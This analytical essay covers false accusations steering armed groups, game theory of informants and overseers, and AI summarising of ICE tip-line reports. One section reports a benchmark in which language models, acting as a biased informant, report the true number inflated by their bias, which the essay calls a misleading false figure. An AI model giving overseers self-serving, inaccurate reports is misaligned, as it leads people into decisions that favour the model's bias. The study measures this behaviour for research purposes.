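Gopal's *How the US Created the Afghan War—and Then Lost It*, in The Nation, describes a similar case in the south-east of the country. In December 2001, nearly a hundred tribal elders set out for Kabul to congratulate Karzai on becoming interim president. The warlord Pacha Khan Zadran blocked the road and demanded that they accept him as their regional leader. When they turned back to find another route, he told the Americans that an al-Qaeda convoy was heading for the capital. American planes bombed the elders for hours, and fifty people died. Soon afterwards,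 an airstrike on the village of Qale Niazi killed 52 people, 25 of them children, by a United Nations count. A tribal commission found that Zadran had supplied the intelligence for that strike too.

Gopal relies heavily on interviews with Afghans who suffered in the raids, some of whom had their own reasons to blame Sherzai. But a senior coalition officer gives much the same account. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), by the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, quotes the British general Nick Carter on Sherzai: "He claimed they were all Taliban, and we believed him." Carter said this drove people into the insurgency. According to The Intercept (2021), the US military and the CIA failed for years to understand how far Afghans were steering raids and airstrikes towards local rivals. The evidence on Abdul Raziq, a later police commander in Kandahar, is weaker. The New York Times reports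 that many Afghans say he used American power to pursue a vendetta against his tribe's old rivals.

These cases don't give an error rate either. Most of the 55 villagers were detained because of where they lived, not because anyone had accused them by name. The cases do show the most complete form of capture, because the raids served Sherzai's goals and damaged those of the Americans. SIGAR found that the Taliban later drew support from communities that American-backed strongmen had victimised.

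### How armed groups tried to screen reports

Armed groups often knew that people were using them, and they tried several remedies. In occupied Greece, a resident could take an accusation to a local committee, which could forward all, some or none of the cases it received. Its members knew the people involved, so they could recognise a grudge. The historian Colin Lucas suggests that revolutionary committees in small French communities usually tried to ignore or play down accusations that had an obvious personal motive. But committees can have grudges of their own, and they can only protect people from malice if their members have little to gain from the arrests. In 1919 Lenin complained that the Cheka, the Soviet secret police, had executed everyone it disliked in Ekaterinoslav and was running a system of bribery and blackmail there.

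During the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya, the British sometimes used several hooded informers at once. The officer Frank Kitson disliked relying on hooded informers because they might accuse people to settle grudges. He reasoned that if there were several, two or three would recognise any real rebel, so an accusation from only one would stand out. He found the process laborious and tiring for the informers, and he doesn't report how many mistakes it prevented. The British also didn't apply this check consistently, since the historian David Anderson found that accusations by hooded informers needed no corroboration.

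The Chinese Communists allowed people to appeal, but the police made the arrests, investigated the cases and largely decided who was guilty, so an appeal had little chance of correcting an error. The procedures proved inadequate even in fairly stable periods, and the Communists suspended them in times of crisis. In one case after the revolution, a local official backed a malicious accusation and forced a villager to sell his property to pay the accuser, but a committee reversed the verdict on appeal. Kalyvas thinks such a reversal would be exceptional in a civil war, where local agents can also terrorise anyone who appeals.

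American commanders in Tal Afar had a list of 1,400 people with suspected links to the insurgents and planned to circulate it among local sheikhs, who could publicly confirm or deny each name. They dropped the plan because few sheikhs would vouch for a suspect or condemn one in front of other Iraqis. Publishing the informants' names instead would make them answerable for what they said, but many would then stop coming forward.

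Bringing in officials from elsewhere did remove some grudges. An American adviser in the Vietnamese province of Phu Yen said that the police chief and the head of the Special Police had no vendettas there because the government had sent them from other places and they knew nobody. But they had to get their information from people who did know each other and still had their own quarrels.

Many overseers punished false accusers. German troops in the occupied Soviet Union imprisoned them and had some whipped in front of their fellow villagers. Italian partisans executed people who had joined them to pursue private vendettas. In the Japanese-occupied Philippines, a man got a soldier drunk and told him that a local official was receiving letters from the town. The soldier shot the official without checking. When he sobered up, he shot the informant too, which may have deterred other false accusers.

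It is hard to tell how well such penalties worked. Medieval inquisitors in Languedoc in southern France often imposed penances on people whose main offence was bearing false witness against the innocent, so they caught some liars, but many people still thought lying was worth the risk. The historian François-Xavier Nérard found that informants in Stalin's Soviet Union faced few or no consequences for false denunciations.

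The Gestapo's 1941 rule instead required people who denounced their spouses to state under oath whether they had started or were considering divorce proceedings. The Minister of Justice added that even an accurate denunciation of a serious crime would not automatically win a divorce case. The oath exposed the informant's stake, which the minister's ruling then reduced. Neither measure required the police to find out whether the accusation was true, which is an advantage for an overseer that can't easily check. No figures show whether denunciations between spouses fell.

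### The three-source rule in Vietnam

The Phoenix programme had the most formal screening rule of any of these cases. From 1968 it coordinated South Vietnamese efforts, with American advice and money, to kill, capture or win over members of the Vietcong's civilian organisation. The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973) states that an arrest order required at least three reports from different agencies and the signature of a Vietnamese official, usually the province chief. Officials wrote this briefing to help William Colby defend the programme at his Senate confirmation hearings, so they had a stake in making Phoenix look careful.

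Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, analysed the programme's own records of 73,712 suspects from July 1970 to December 1972. The programme counted a suspect as "confirmed" if three different sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified them. This is looser than always requiring three sources, because someone has to decide what is irrefutable.

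The rule also can't have covered everyone. The table shows what happened to the 49,756 people the database lists as "neutralised", the programme's term for those killed, captured or persuaded to defect. The right-hand column, calculated from Douglass's rounded percentages, gives the number who were not on any blacklist beforehand.

| Outcome | People | Not on any list beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 15,438 | about 6,100 (40%) |
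| Captured | 22,215 | about 11,000 (50%) |
| Defected | 12,103 | about 8,400 (70%) |

Excluding defectors, about 17,000 of the people government forces killed or captured, roughly 45%, had been unknown to them. Three agencies can't have reported on someone the security forces had never heard of. CIA officials did limit their claim to suspects who lived among the population with government identity cards, and said that most of those killed had died in combat. The claim may be accurate for those suspects, but we can learn little from it about the people soldiers picked up in large sweeps and identified afterwards.

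Even where the agencies did file three reports, these were stronger evidence than one report only to the extent that they were independent. In the earlier district of 1,000 residents, one report raised the chance of guilt from 2% to 23%. Three independent reports with the same accuracy would raise it to almost 99%. If all three agencies had spoken to the same farmer, the chance of guilt would still be 23%.

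The database can't show whether confirmation made any difference. In 2007 Kalyvas and Kocher used it to compare confirmed suspects with unconfirmed ones, and found that the confirmed suspects, who presumably had more evidence against them, were much less likely to be killed, captured or persuaded to defect. This would have meant that the guilty could be safer than the innocent, but Douglass traced the result to an error archivists made when they converted the old computer files. They turned blank entries into "No", so all 48,074 records that officials had created after a person's death, capture or defection counted as unconfirmed.

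Quotas worked against careful screening. The South Vietnamese government gave each area a target based on the estimated strength of the Vietcong organisation there, which the CIA briefing describes as a way to motivate officials. But if a district has 20 members and a quota of 30, officials can meet the quota only by naming at least 10 people who aren't members. The planners also set separate targets for senior members to stop officials from filling the quota with minor ones. Douglass found that about half of the people neutralised held low-priority support positions and only about a fifth were full party members. He warns that this may reflect the make-up of the organisation, so it doesn't prove that quotas lowered the standard.

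People who worked in Phoenix disagreed about its accuracy. Herrington, the American adviser in Hiep Hoa, maintained that the overwhelming majority of those captured were taken on credible evidence, not because of one person's grudge. Another US adviser said that officials did falsify data and target personal enemies, but were usually disciplined when caught. A CIA adviser remembered asking whether a man on the blacklist was really in the Vietcong or just a business rival of the province chief, who was often the official who had to sign an arrest order.

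### Why cross-checking failed in wartime

Kalyvas thinks the most effective remedy is probably to cross-check accusations and punish false ones, but he found very few civil wars in which armed groups did this well. An American officer in Iraq who had heard many contradictory stories from informers and their victims said, "I am not freaking Sherlock Holmes." Cross-checking takes investigators who can travel safely, witnesses who dare to talk and files that let offices compare reports. An armed group may have these where it has full control, but it lacks all of them in contested areas.

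Institutions with more time and staff were better at screening denunciations. The Spanish Inquisition could often tell true accusations from false ones, though a villager in the 1480s claimed that false witnesses had sent 1,500 people to the stake in Castile. In Kalyvas's view, authoritarian states generally put more effort into screening than armed groups in civil wars did.

Once armed groups had a list of names, they looked for visible signs that a person was likely to be disloyal instead of investigating. Indian security forces in Punjab looked for young Sikh men with long beards and turbans. The Nicaraguan contras, who were fighting the left-wing Sandinista government, suspected rural teachers and health workers. In one Greek village, the rebels killed the mayor, probably because the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry denounced him. As mayor he also met the occupation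 authorities often, and Kalyvas thinks this may have been the deciding factor.

Profiling offers little protection against a shrewd informant. It may expose someone who accuses people at random, but a man with several enemies can name the one who looks most like a rebel. The profile then seems to confirm his report but adds almost nothing to it. Sherzai's reports about Maiwand passed this kind of test because his rivals' tribes had once backed the Taliban. The inquisitors in Languedoc similarly failed to screen out false accusations against people who had offended powerful locals.

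When in doubt, many groups preferred punishing the innocent to letting the guilty go. Some Vietnamese insurgents had the slogan "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly." Around 1900, US commanders in the Philippines ordered officers to arrest people they strongly suspected without waiting for enough evidence to convict them in court. An Italian partisan argued that the only proof of a betrayal might be the death or arrest of someone on his own side, and he accepted that acting earlier would mean condemning innocent people.

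### Deterrence without accuracy

Such mistakes did not necessarily make violence less effective. The British officials who concluded in 1921 that the IRA kept killing the wrong people also thought its campaign against informers was working very well. Writers on Phoenix have described it as both inaccurate and highly effective, and Kalyvas found that mistaken killings in Greece still frightened people into obedience. These are judgements by participants and historians, not measurements of how many people stopped helping the enemy, but they come from both sides of several wars.

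This is partly because punishment can give people a good reason to obey even when most of its victims are innocent. In the district with 20 guilty residents, soldiers who acted on every report would punish mostly innocent people. But a guilty resident would face a 30% chance of punishment and an innocent one only 2%, so anyone who stopped helping the rebels would be much safer.

This explanation fits Ireland less well. If the IRA never suspected most of the real informers, informing may have added little to a person's risk. People must then have been afraid because of what they believed about the IRA, and Kalyvas argues that such beliefs can survive many mistakes. Residents who think that a group has informers everywhere tend to assume that it had a reason for each killing. The Shining Path encouraged this belief with the slogan that the party had "a thousand eyes and a thousand ears". Local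 agents also help the group to avoid mistakes that everyone would notice, such as killing a well-known supporter. People who still have doubts are afraid to voice them. After the Vietcong executed four people as paid government agents, a villager said that nobody could tell whether the charge was true and nobody dared to say anything.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta suggested to Kalyvas that a group's best strategy would be to kill people at random and pretend to have chosen them, which would save it the trouble of gathering information. Kalyvas replies that this is hard to carry out, because a group needs a network of local agents to look credible, and once it has one, some of its victims will be guilty anyway. Random killing would also produce too many obvious mistakes.

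The raids in Maiwand were so damaging because the mistakes were obvious. Burget Khan had publicly supported the new government, so thousands of people knew the Americans had attacked a friend. Villagers who had once greeted the soldiers began to carry weapons, and some fought back. Denunciations had similar effects elsewhere. A Guatemalan woman said she joined the guerrillas so that a jealous neighbour could not get her killed by denouncing her to the army.

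An overseer thus suffers for its errors mainly when other people can see them. The relatives of someone falsely denounced usually know the truth, but they may be too frightened to speak, and neighbours tend not to believe a family that defends its own. While the errors stay hidden, the overseer gets the obedience it wanted and few complaints, so it has little reason to devote time and staff to checking its informants' claims.

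## What can an overseer learn from someone who wants to sway it?

An overseer that cannot check a claim can still learn something from an informant who wants to sway it, provided the two do not disagree too much about what should be done. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much, using a model in which an informant knows the truth and an overseer must act without knowing it. Economists call the informant's messages cheap talk because they are free to send and nobody can check them.

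### A mayor who wants slightly too much

Suppose a flood has hit a town and a relief agency must decide how much aid to send. The mayor knows how bad the damage is, but the agency cannot visit. The damage is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The agency wants the aid to equal the damage, the mayor wants it to be 0.1 higher, and both know this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual aid and the amount it wants.

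The mayor can't credibly report the exact figure. If the agency believed the report, a mayor with damage of 0.4 would say 0.5. The agency would expect that and subtract 0.1, so the mayor would say 0.6, and so on.

A vaguer message can survive it. Suppose the mayor says only whether the damage is below or above some cutoff t. An agency that hears "below" does best to send the average of the values from 0 to t, which is t/2. If it hears "above", it sends (1 + t)/2. A mayor whose damage is exactly t must find the two amounts equally good, because otherwise mayors just to one side of the cutoff would gain by sending the wrong message. Write b for the mayor's bias. The amount this mayor wants, t + b, must then lie halfway between the two awards:

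t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

Solving for t gives:

t = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the agency sends either 0.15 or 0.65. A mayor with damage of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A mayor with damage of 0.2 wants 0.3, so he or she does better by being honest and getting 0.15 than by lying and getting 0.65. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

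The cutoff falls as the bias grows, and reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. Every mayor would then say "above", so the message would carry no information.

The mayor can credibly send more distinct messages only if the bias is smaller. By the same reasoning about cutoffs, each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it, where b is the bias. With three messages, the widths would be w, w + 4b and w + 8b. They have to add up to 1, so w = (1 − 12b)/3, which is positive only if b is below one twelfth, or about 0.083. A mayor with a bias of 0.1 can therefore send at most two distinct messages that the agency has reason to believe.

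The higher intervals are wider because the mayor wants more aid. "Below 0.3" is fairly precise, while "above 0.3" covers a range more than twice as wide. So an overseer can learn more from a claim that goes against the informant's interest than from one that serves it.

Even one crude message is useful. Without it, the agency would send 0.5 to every town and would typically be off by 0.29 (the square root of the average squared error). The message reduces that typical error to 0.18. The mayor gains nothing on average from wanting more, because the agency allows for the bias and the average award equals the average damage. Both sides would be better off if the agency could see the damage for itself. The award would then always be 0.1 less than the mayor wants, whereas under the two-message equilibrium it typically differs from what the mayor wants by 0.20.

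The game also has an equilibrium in which the agency ignores the mayor, so the mayor has no reason to say anything meaningful. But Crawford and Sobel show, under further assumptions, that before the informant learns the truth, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, and that the closer their preferences are, the better the overseer does in it. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

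The model requires the overseer to know the direction and size of the bias. A patrol that has never heard of the disputed field can't work out how far to discount a farmer's accusation. And if the farmer wants the neighbour gone whether or not the neighbour is guilty, the soldiers learn nothing from the accusation alone, since the farmer would make it either way. An overseer that audits some reports, or pays for accurate ones, changes the incentives, because the informant then has something to lose by lying.

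### Language models in the mayor's place

People tend to reveal more than the model predicts. In laboratory versions of the game, Cai and Wang (2006) found that players conveyed less information as their interests diverged, which fits the theory, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same when they are the informant.

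In this benchmark, published in June 2026, researchers gave each of eight models the true number, the model's bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for one short message. They used five biases and three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that told it honesty was important. They tested each model on the same 200 random numbers under every combination of bias and prompt. Four were ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B), and four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Including some additional tests, the study collected 39,569 messages.

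The overseer was a statistical program that had learned from each model's other messages which true numbers tended to go with which messages. The table shows how much of the information about the true number reached the overseer, from 0% (none) to 100% (all). The averages exclude Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Messages in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
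|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models stated the true number plus their bias rather than being vague. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of that sum. Models told to maximise their payoff behaved almost the same as models told to be honest.

A model with a bias of 0.12 that sees 0.40 and reports 0.52 has given a false figure, so it would be misleading to call the report honest. An overseer that took the figure at face value would make exactly the decision the model's bias favors. The program can recover the information only because it has learned to subtract the exaggeration. A person who consults a sales assistant once has no past reports from which to learn that correction.

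The researchers then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20–64%, and the chat models almost never did. The stronger models could therefore produce the strategic answer once prompted, but the hint left the model worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. Against a program that removes a constant exaggeration, a model that reveals everything loses only the square of its bias, or about 0.014 when the bias is 0.12. In the equilibrium, the overseer's imprecision adds to this loss and brings it to about 0.050.

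The models may not have calculated the intervals, since the formula is standard and was probably in their training data. To check, the researchers suggested two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the suggestion and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly went along with the impossible number, so it may have calculated its earlier right answer or just filled in a familiar pattern.

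The analysis was wrong at first because the program that read the messages treated interval labels and endpoints as points on one scale. It scored GPT-5.5 as using two intervals when the model had listed the correct seven. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error by checking the text of the messages directly, and they based their comparison of chat and reasoning models on that check.

The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark does not show how a model would behave when it could benefit from being vague or deceptive. The prompt assigned the models a payoff in a single round of an abstract game. The results are weak evidence about an assistant whose training rewarded it for making sales, or about a customer who doesn't know the assistant was trained that way.

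### When claims can be proved

An overseer can more easily use claims that the informant can withhold but can't fake. For example, the mayor can withhold a certified survey of the flood damage but can't alter the number in it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such claims to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 and contrasts it with the cheap-talk tradition.

Suppose every mayor has such a survey and wants as much aid as possible. The agency can then learn every town's damage, whereas it would learn nothing from these mayors through cheap talk. If it gave 0.5 to every town that sent no survey, all the mayors with damage above 0.5 would send theirs. The remaining towns would have average damage of 0.25, so the agency would cut their award to 0.25, and then every mayor with damage above 0.25 would send the survey too. This continues until only a town with no damage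 has nothing to gain from sending one. The agency can therefore infer that a town that sends no survey had no damage.

This reasoning works only if the agency knows that the mayor has a survey. If half the towns have none and the agency can't tell which, a silent mayor may have no survey or may be withholding one. With the same uniform damage, the average damage across all silent towns is about 0.41, so mayors whose surveys show less than that will withhold them. Similarly, soldiers can't tell whether a villager who names nobody is hiding something or knows nothing.

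However, an informant's proof does not have to be perfect for the overseer to learn from it. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models an informant who investigates in secret and can misreport the findings only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the overseer is as sceptical as possible of the informant's claims and still learns everything the informant found. Escudé also shows that, in one sense, informants benefit when their claims are easier to verify. The mayor in the cheap-talk game, by contrast, loses because nothing the mayor says can make an exact figure believable.

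Hearing several interested parties and letting them expose each other does not always spare an overseer this reasoning. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied competition between parties who make provable claims. They found that it may be unnecessary if the overseer is sophisticated and well informed about both the issue and what the parties want, because the overseer's scepticism is then enough. If the overseer lacks those advantages, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

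*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains why opposition helps. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an unsophisticated overseer knows only what somebody shows it. When two parties want opposite decisions, a fact that hurts one tends to help the other, so someone has a reason to bring it forward. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) gives the example of the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules presented a lot of evidence on health and the environment and almost none on the economy. Their opponents talked mostly about jobs in the car industry. Neither side gave a fair account, but a member who listened to both heard about the economic effects as well as those on health and the environment.

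Competing parties won't reveal a fact that they all prefer to hide. Two builders competing for a bridge contract will point out flaws in each other's designs, but neither will mention that the town doesn't need a bridge. Competition also can't help an overseer that has already decided whom to believe, as US forces in Kandahar had when they trusted Sherzai.

### Two informants who can't prove anything

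Consulting several informants can help even when they can't prove their claims and face no penalty for lying, depending on how their biases relate. Suppose the mayor and the town's engineer both know the flood damage and both want too much aid. The agency asks them separately and acts on the lower figure. If either tells the truth, the other can't raise the award by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it, so honesty is an equilibrium.

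Battaglini points out that this fails easily. If the two can talk beforehand, they can agree to exaggerate together, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. Honest mistakes can also undermine it. If the engineer sometimes overestimates the damage, the mayor's figure will sometimes be the lower one and determine the award, so the mayor gains by adding a little to it. When two informants have opposing interests, honest equilibria can still exist if the range of possible truths is wide enough. But the overseer has to interpret disagreements in contrived ways, and Battaglini shows that no honest equilibrium of this kind survives even a tiny chance of error.

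An overseer would have an easier task if it could publicly commit in advance to choosing something both informants hated whenever their reports differed. But a relief agency that received two different figures would not want to abandon the flood victims, and the mayor and the engineer would know that.

An overseer can learn much more when the decision has two parts. Suppose the agency must set aid for housing and aid for roads. A builders' association wants too much spent on housing and a haulage firm wants too much spent on roads, but each agrees with the agency about the other kind of aid. If both know the full extent of the damage, the agency should ask the haulage firm about housing and the builders' association about roads, so that each controls only the part of the decision on which it agrees with the agency.

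This works even if every informant is biased on both parts. Suppose the builders want both amounts to be 0.1 higher. They agree with the agency about the difference between the two amounts, so it can rely on them for that difference. If the hauliers want 0.1 more for roads and 0.1 less for housing, they agree with the agency about the total, so it can rely on them for the total. In the 2002 published version of the paper, Battaglini concludes that full revelation is generally possible with more than one informant and more than one dimension, however large the conflict of interest, because what matters is the direction of the biases. Battaglini suggests that this could explain why the US Congress takes information from committees whose members have far more extreme preferences than the chamber as a whole.

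The method fails if the two biases lie along the same line, because then the agency can't find separate questions on which each informant is neutral. The agency must also know the direction of each bias, and both informants must know the whole truth. The proof assumes that the truth can take any value, so every pair of reports describes a possible situation. If the range were limited, some pairs would describe impossible situations, and the agency would have to decide how to interpret them.

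A patrol deciding whether a villager is guilty rarely meets these conditions. It has a single question, and the people who know the answer often come from two families on opposite sides of one quarrel.

Battaglini also shows that, with the squared losses used here, informants in the two-part case cannot profit from agreeing on a lie beforehand, because at least one of them would do better by breaking the agreement. This result covers only agreements that informants would keep voluntarily, not ones enforced by bribes or threats.

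### Paying people to argue each side

So far, the informants have already known the facts, but often someone must first spend time and money to find them. The overseer can then hire either one neutral investigator or an advocate for each side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue for the second option in *Advocates*.

In Beniers and colleagues' model, an overseer can choose project A, choose project B or leave things as they are. There may be evidence for A and evidence for B, and if both turn up they cancel out, so the overseer changes nothing. The overseer can't write a contract that pays for evidence, because no court could verify what someone found or how hard they looked, so it can only make pay depend on the final decision.

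Suppose a search for evidence on one project costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time, and a neutral investigator gets 10 if the decision changes. Once the investigator has found evidence for A, they do best to stop. Searching for evidence on B would cost 1 and carry a 40% chance of cancelling the first finding, so the expected reward would drop from 10 to 6 before subtracting the cost of the search. Paying the investigator when nothing changes doesn't solve the problem, because the easiest way to earn that money is to do no work.

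With two advocates, the overseer pays one only if project A is chosen and the other only if project B is chosen. Each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. With a prize of about 4.2, each advocate's expected pay just covers the cost of searching. Neither has a reason to stop early. The overseer gets evidence on both projects because each advocate is rewarded for supporting only one.

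Beniers and colleagues find that paying opposing advocates to search for evidence becomes more expensive when the evidence arrives over time. If the advocate for A succeeds early, B's advocate can achieve at most a draw. The overseer must therefore pay for draws to keep B's advocate working, but an advocate can sometimes get a draw without working, so both are paid more than enough to compensate them for their effort. Having them search in turn reduces the overpayment but makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. The researchers compare searching in turn to government budgeting, in which spending ministries first argue for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

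Their version of the model assumes that advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence. Competition can also weaken the incentive to look for evidence, because each expert may expect somebody else to find it. In a separate paper, Dur shows that rival political advisers may be less willing to produce information than a single one. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* similarly finds that an overseer may prefer to hear from one biased expert even when others with the opposite bias are available. Whether two advocates are better than one informant thus depends on how the overseer rewards them and how far their interests conflict.

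### When the informant sides with the person it reports on

Advocates are useful because they want different decisions, so they stop being useful if they make a deal with each other. The same danger arises whenever an informant reports on someone who can reward a favourable report. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies this danger in a three-level model with an employer, a supervisor and a worker.

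In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the employer can't judge their quality when deciding what to pay. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If nobody can make secret payments, the employer has an easy solution. It pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and it pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

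Paying the engineer the same amount regardless of what they report is meant to remove their stake in the answer, but a secret payment from the worker can restore it. Suppose a bad report costs the worker 100. The worker can offer the engineer 50 to leave out the faults, and both are then 50 better off than if the engineer had told the truth. In the extreme version of the example, where the employer sees only that the parts arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the employer would do better not to hire an engineer.

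Tirole notes that the employer can recover some control by tying the engineer's pay to something it later observes that is related to quality, such as the number of parts customers return. The employer could also outbid the worker, say by paying the engineer 120 for every bad report. That is expensive, and if the engineer can invent faults, it also lets the engineer profit from accusing good workers or threatening to. The quotas in the Phoenix programme created a similar incentive.

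Most hidden payments inside organisations are favours rather than money, which makes them hard to ban. As evidence that supervisors form coalitions with the people they oversee, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied an accounting agency in Paris and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information about the workshops from their foremen, who usually took the employees' side. This shows that supervisors shield the people below them, but we can't tell from it how much the employer lost as a result.

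How much collusion matters also depends on whether the supervisor can prove what they report. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds that when a supervisor monitors a worker's effort, possible collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor's report is verifiable ("hard" information). The result covers only one kind of monitoring, but it suggests that demanding evidence with each report protects against informants who are friendly to the person they report on, as well as hostile ones.

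Long relationships make collusion easier because people who expect to work together for years can trade favours and punish anyone who breaks a promise. Tirole argues that this helps explain why organisations bring in outside consultants, rotate civil servants between posts and rely on impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion.

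## What happens when AI systems sort or act on reports about other people?

AI systems that handle accusations help to decide which reports people read first and which families or accounts look suspicious. They rarely punish anyone directly, but an informant who can influence the system can influence the overseer who uses it. The tip line run by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the closest modern parallel to the patrol that relies on villagers for names. Anyone can use it to accuse anyone else, anonymously if they prefer, and since May 2025 a language model has processed tips submitted through the agency's website.

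### What the model adds to a tip

According to the AI inventory of DHS, ICE's parent department, the model summarizes each web tip in English, whatever language the informant used, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. The data-analysis company Palantir supplies the system, which uses commercially available models with no further training on the agency's own data.

DHS argues that staff spent too long reading and sorting tips by hand. It expects them to find tips in urgent categories sooner with the model, which also gives analysts a rough idea of each tip before they read it. The number of tips makes this a serious argument. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), an official notice about the tip form, ICE estimated that 515,358 people would send tips. A report about a trafficked child could easily wait behind hundreds of complaints about noisy neighbours. DHS also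 had political reasons to want a more responsive tip line. It promised the line more staff and resources after an attack in Boulder, Colorado, allegedly committed by someone who had overstayed a visa, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line* (2025).

Analysts still do the research. According to the notice, they search immigration and law-enforcement databases, write a report on what they find and refer leads to the office responsible for the area. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Tipline* (2012) describes a similar routine that long predates the language model. Staff looked for earlier tips about the same matter and merged duplicates, which kept one accusation from looking like several. A supervisor then decided whether to forward the tip to a field office. DHS promised that agents would always investigate and verify a tip before using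 it to act against anyone.

If agents keep that promise today, a false tip alone can't get someone deported. It can still lead investigators to interview the accused, which DHS listed as one way to check a tip. The accused has little chance to correct the record, because DHS does not tell people when someone reports them. Under the 2012 rules, even tips that the supervisor rejected went into a database that other investigators could search, and DHS proposed to keep them for ten years.

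Checking also takes time. In October 2025 ICE published plans to hire 100 contractors for the tip line, as Tompkins reported in the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. Each would have to process at least 80 web tips and 18 phone tips per shift. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that leaves just under five minutes per tip, which may be enough to discard a prank but not to discover that two families have been fighting over a fence for years. These figures are proposed requirements and don't measure how contractors actually worked, since ICE was still asking for comments on the plan.

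### Why there are no public accuracy figures

DHS's inventory entry gives no figure for how often the model picks the wrong category or leaves something important out of a summary. DHS listed the tip tool as not "high-impact", which helps to explain the missing figure. Under government policy, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, watch for harm and offer a way to appeal, but DHS did not have to do any of this for the tip tool.

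The policy presumes that certain uses in law enforcement are high-impact, but officials can override this presumption for a particular tool. DHS did so for 46 of its active systems, mostly on the grounds that they only support decisions made by people. It did not include the tip tool in this group and listed it only as "not high-impact".

That classification fits the policy's wording if analysts research every tip themselves. It fits less well with DHS's claim that the tool helps staff act sooner on the tips it recommends as urgent. When staff have more tips than they can investigate properly, the order in which they read them affects who gets investigated. Because of a mistaken category, agents could quickly go after one person while a real victim waits.

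Other parts of the inventory also lack detail. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that more than 80% of the risk management fields appeared to be empty across all records. DHS filled in most of these sections for high-impact systems in a July 2026 update. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department erased the sections for one border-control tool when it moved the tool to a lower category. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, objected that the department gives the least explanation for the decisions that most need one.

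### What tip-line records show about motives

Released records from tip lines show that some informants use immigration enforcement in private quarrels, though they don't show how many. The most recent come from Florida, where the state police set up an online form in March 2025 for reporting agencies that weren't complying with the state's immigration laws. Suncoast Searchlight's *Florida residents use FDLE immigration tip line to report neighbors, acquaintances* (2026) describes the 17 tips that arrived in the first months. Three seemed to be about people the informant had a personal quarrel with, and two others complained of loud parties. One person accused a wife of adultery and a secret second marriage, and asked the state to consider deporting her.

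Some of the Florida informants had political motives instead. A man in Orlando who reported his neighbours told the reporter that undocumented people had "infiltrated" his area and that local agencies were doing too little to help ICE. A woman who had accused a landlord of renting to undocumented immigrants later compared ICE's tactics to Nazi Germany. Seventeen tips are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the form wasn't meant for reports about private individuals.

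A larger set of records comes from VOICE, a hotline that the first Trump administration opened in April 2017 to help victims of crimes by deportable immigrants. Splinter's *This Is What It Looks Like When the President Asks People to Snitch* draws on internal call logs from the hotline's first months. One man reported his stepson and asked the staff not to let his wife find out. A woman reported someone who would not let her see her granddaughter. Another caller gave the time and place of a divorce hearing where ICE could find the person they were accusing. Someone also reported a dance studio employee who was allegedly planning to open a rival studio.

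Several people reported a spouse who had accused them of domestic violence. These callers may have been falsely accused, as they claimed, or they may have been abusers who wanted to get rid of a witness. The person who answered the phone couldn't tell which, and a reader of the log can't either.

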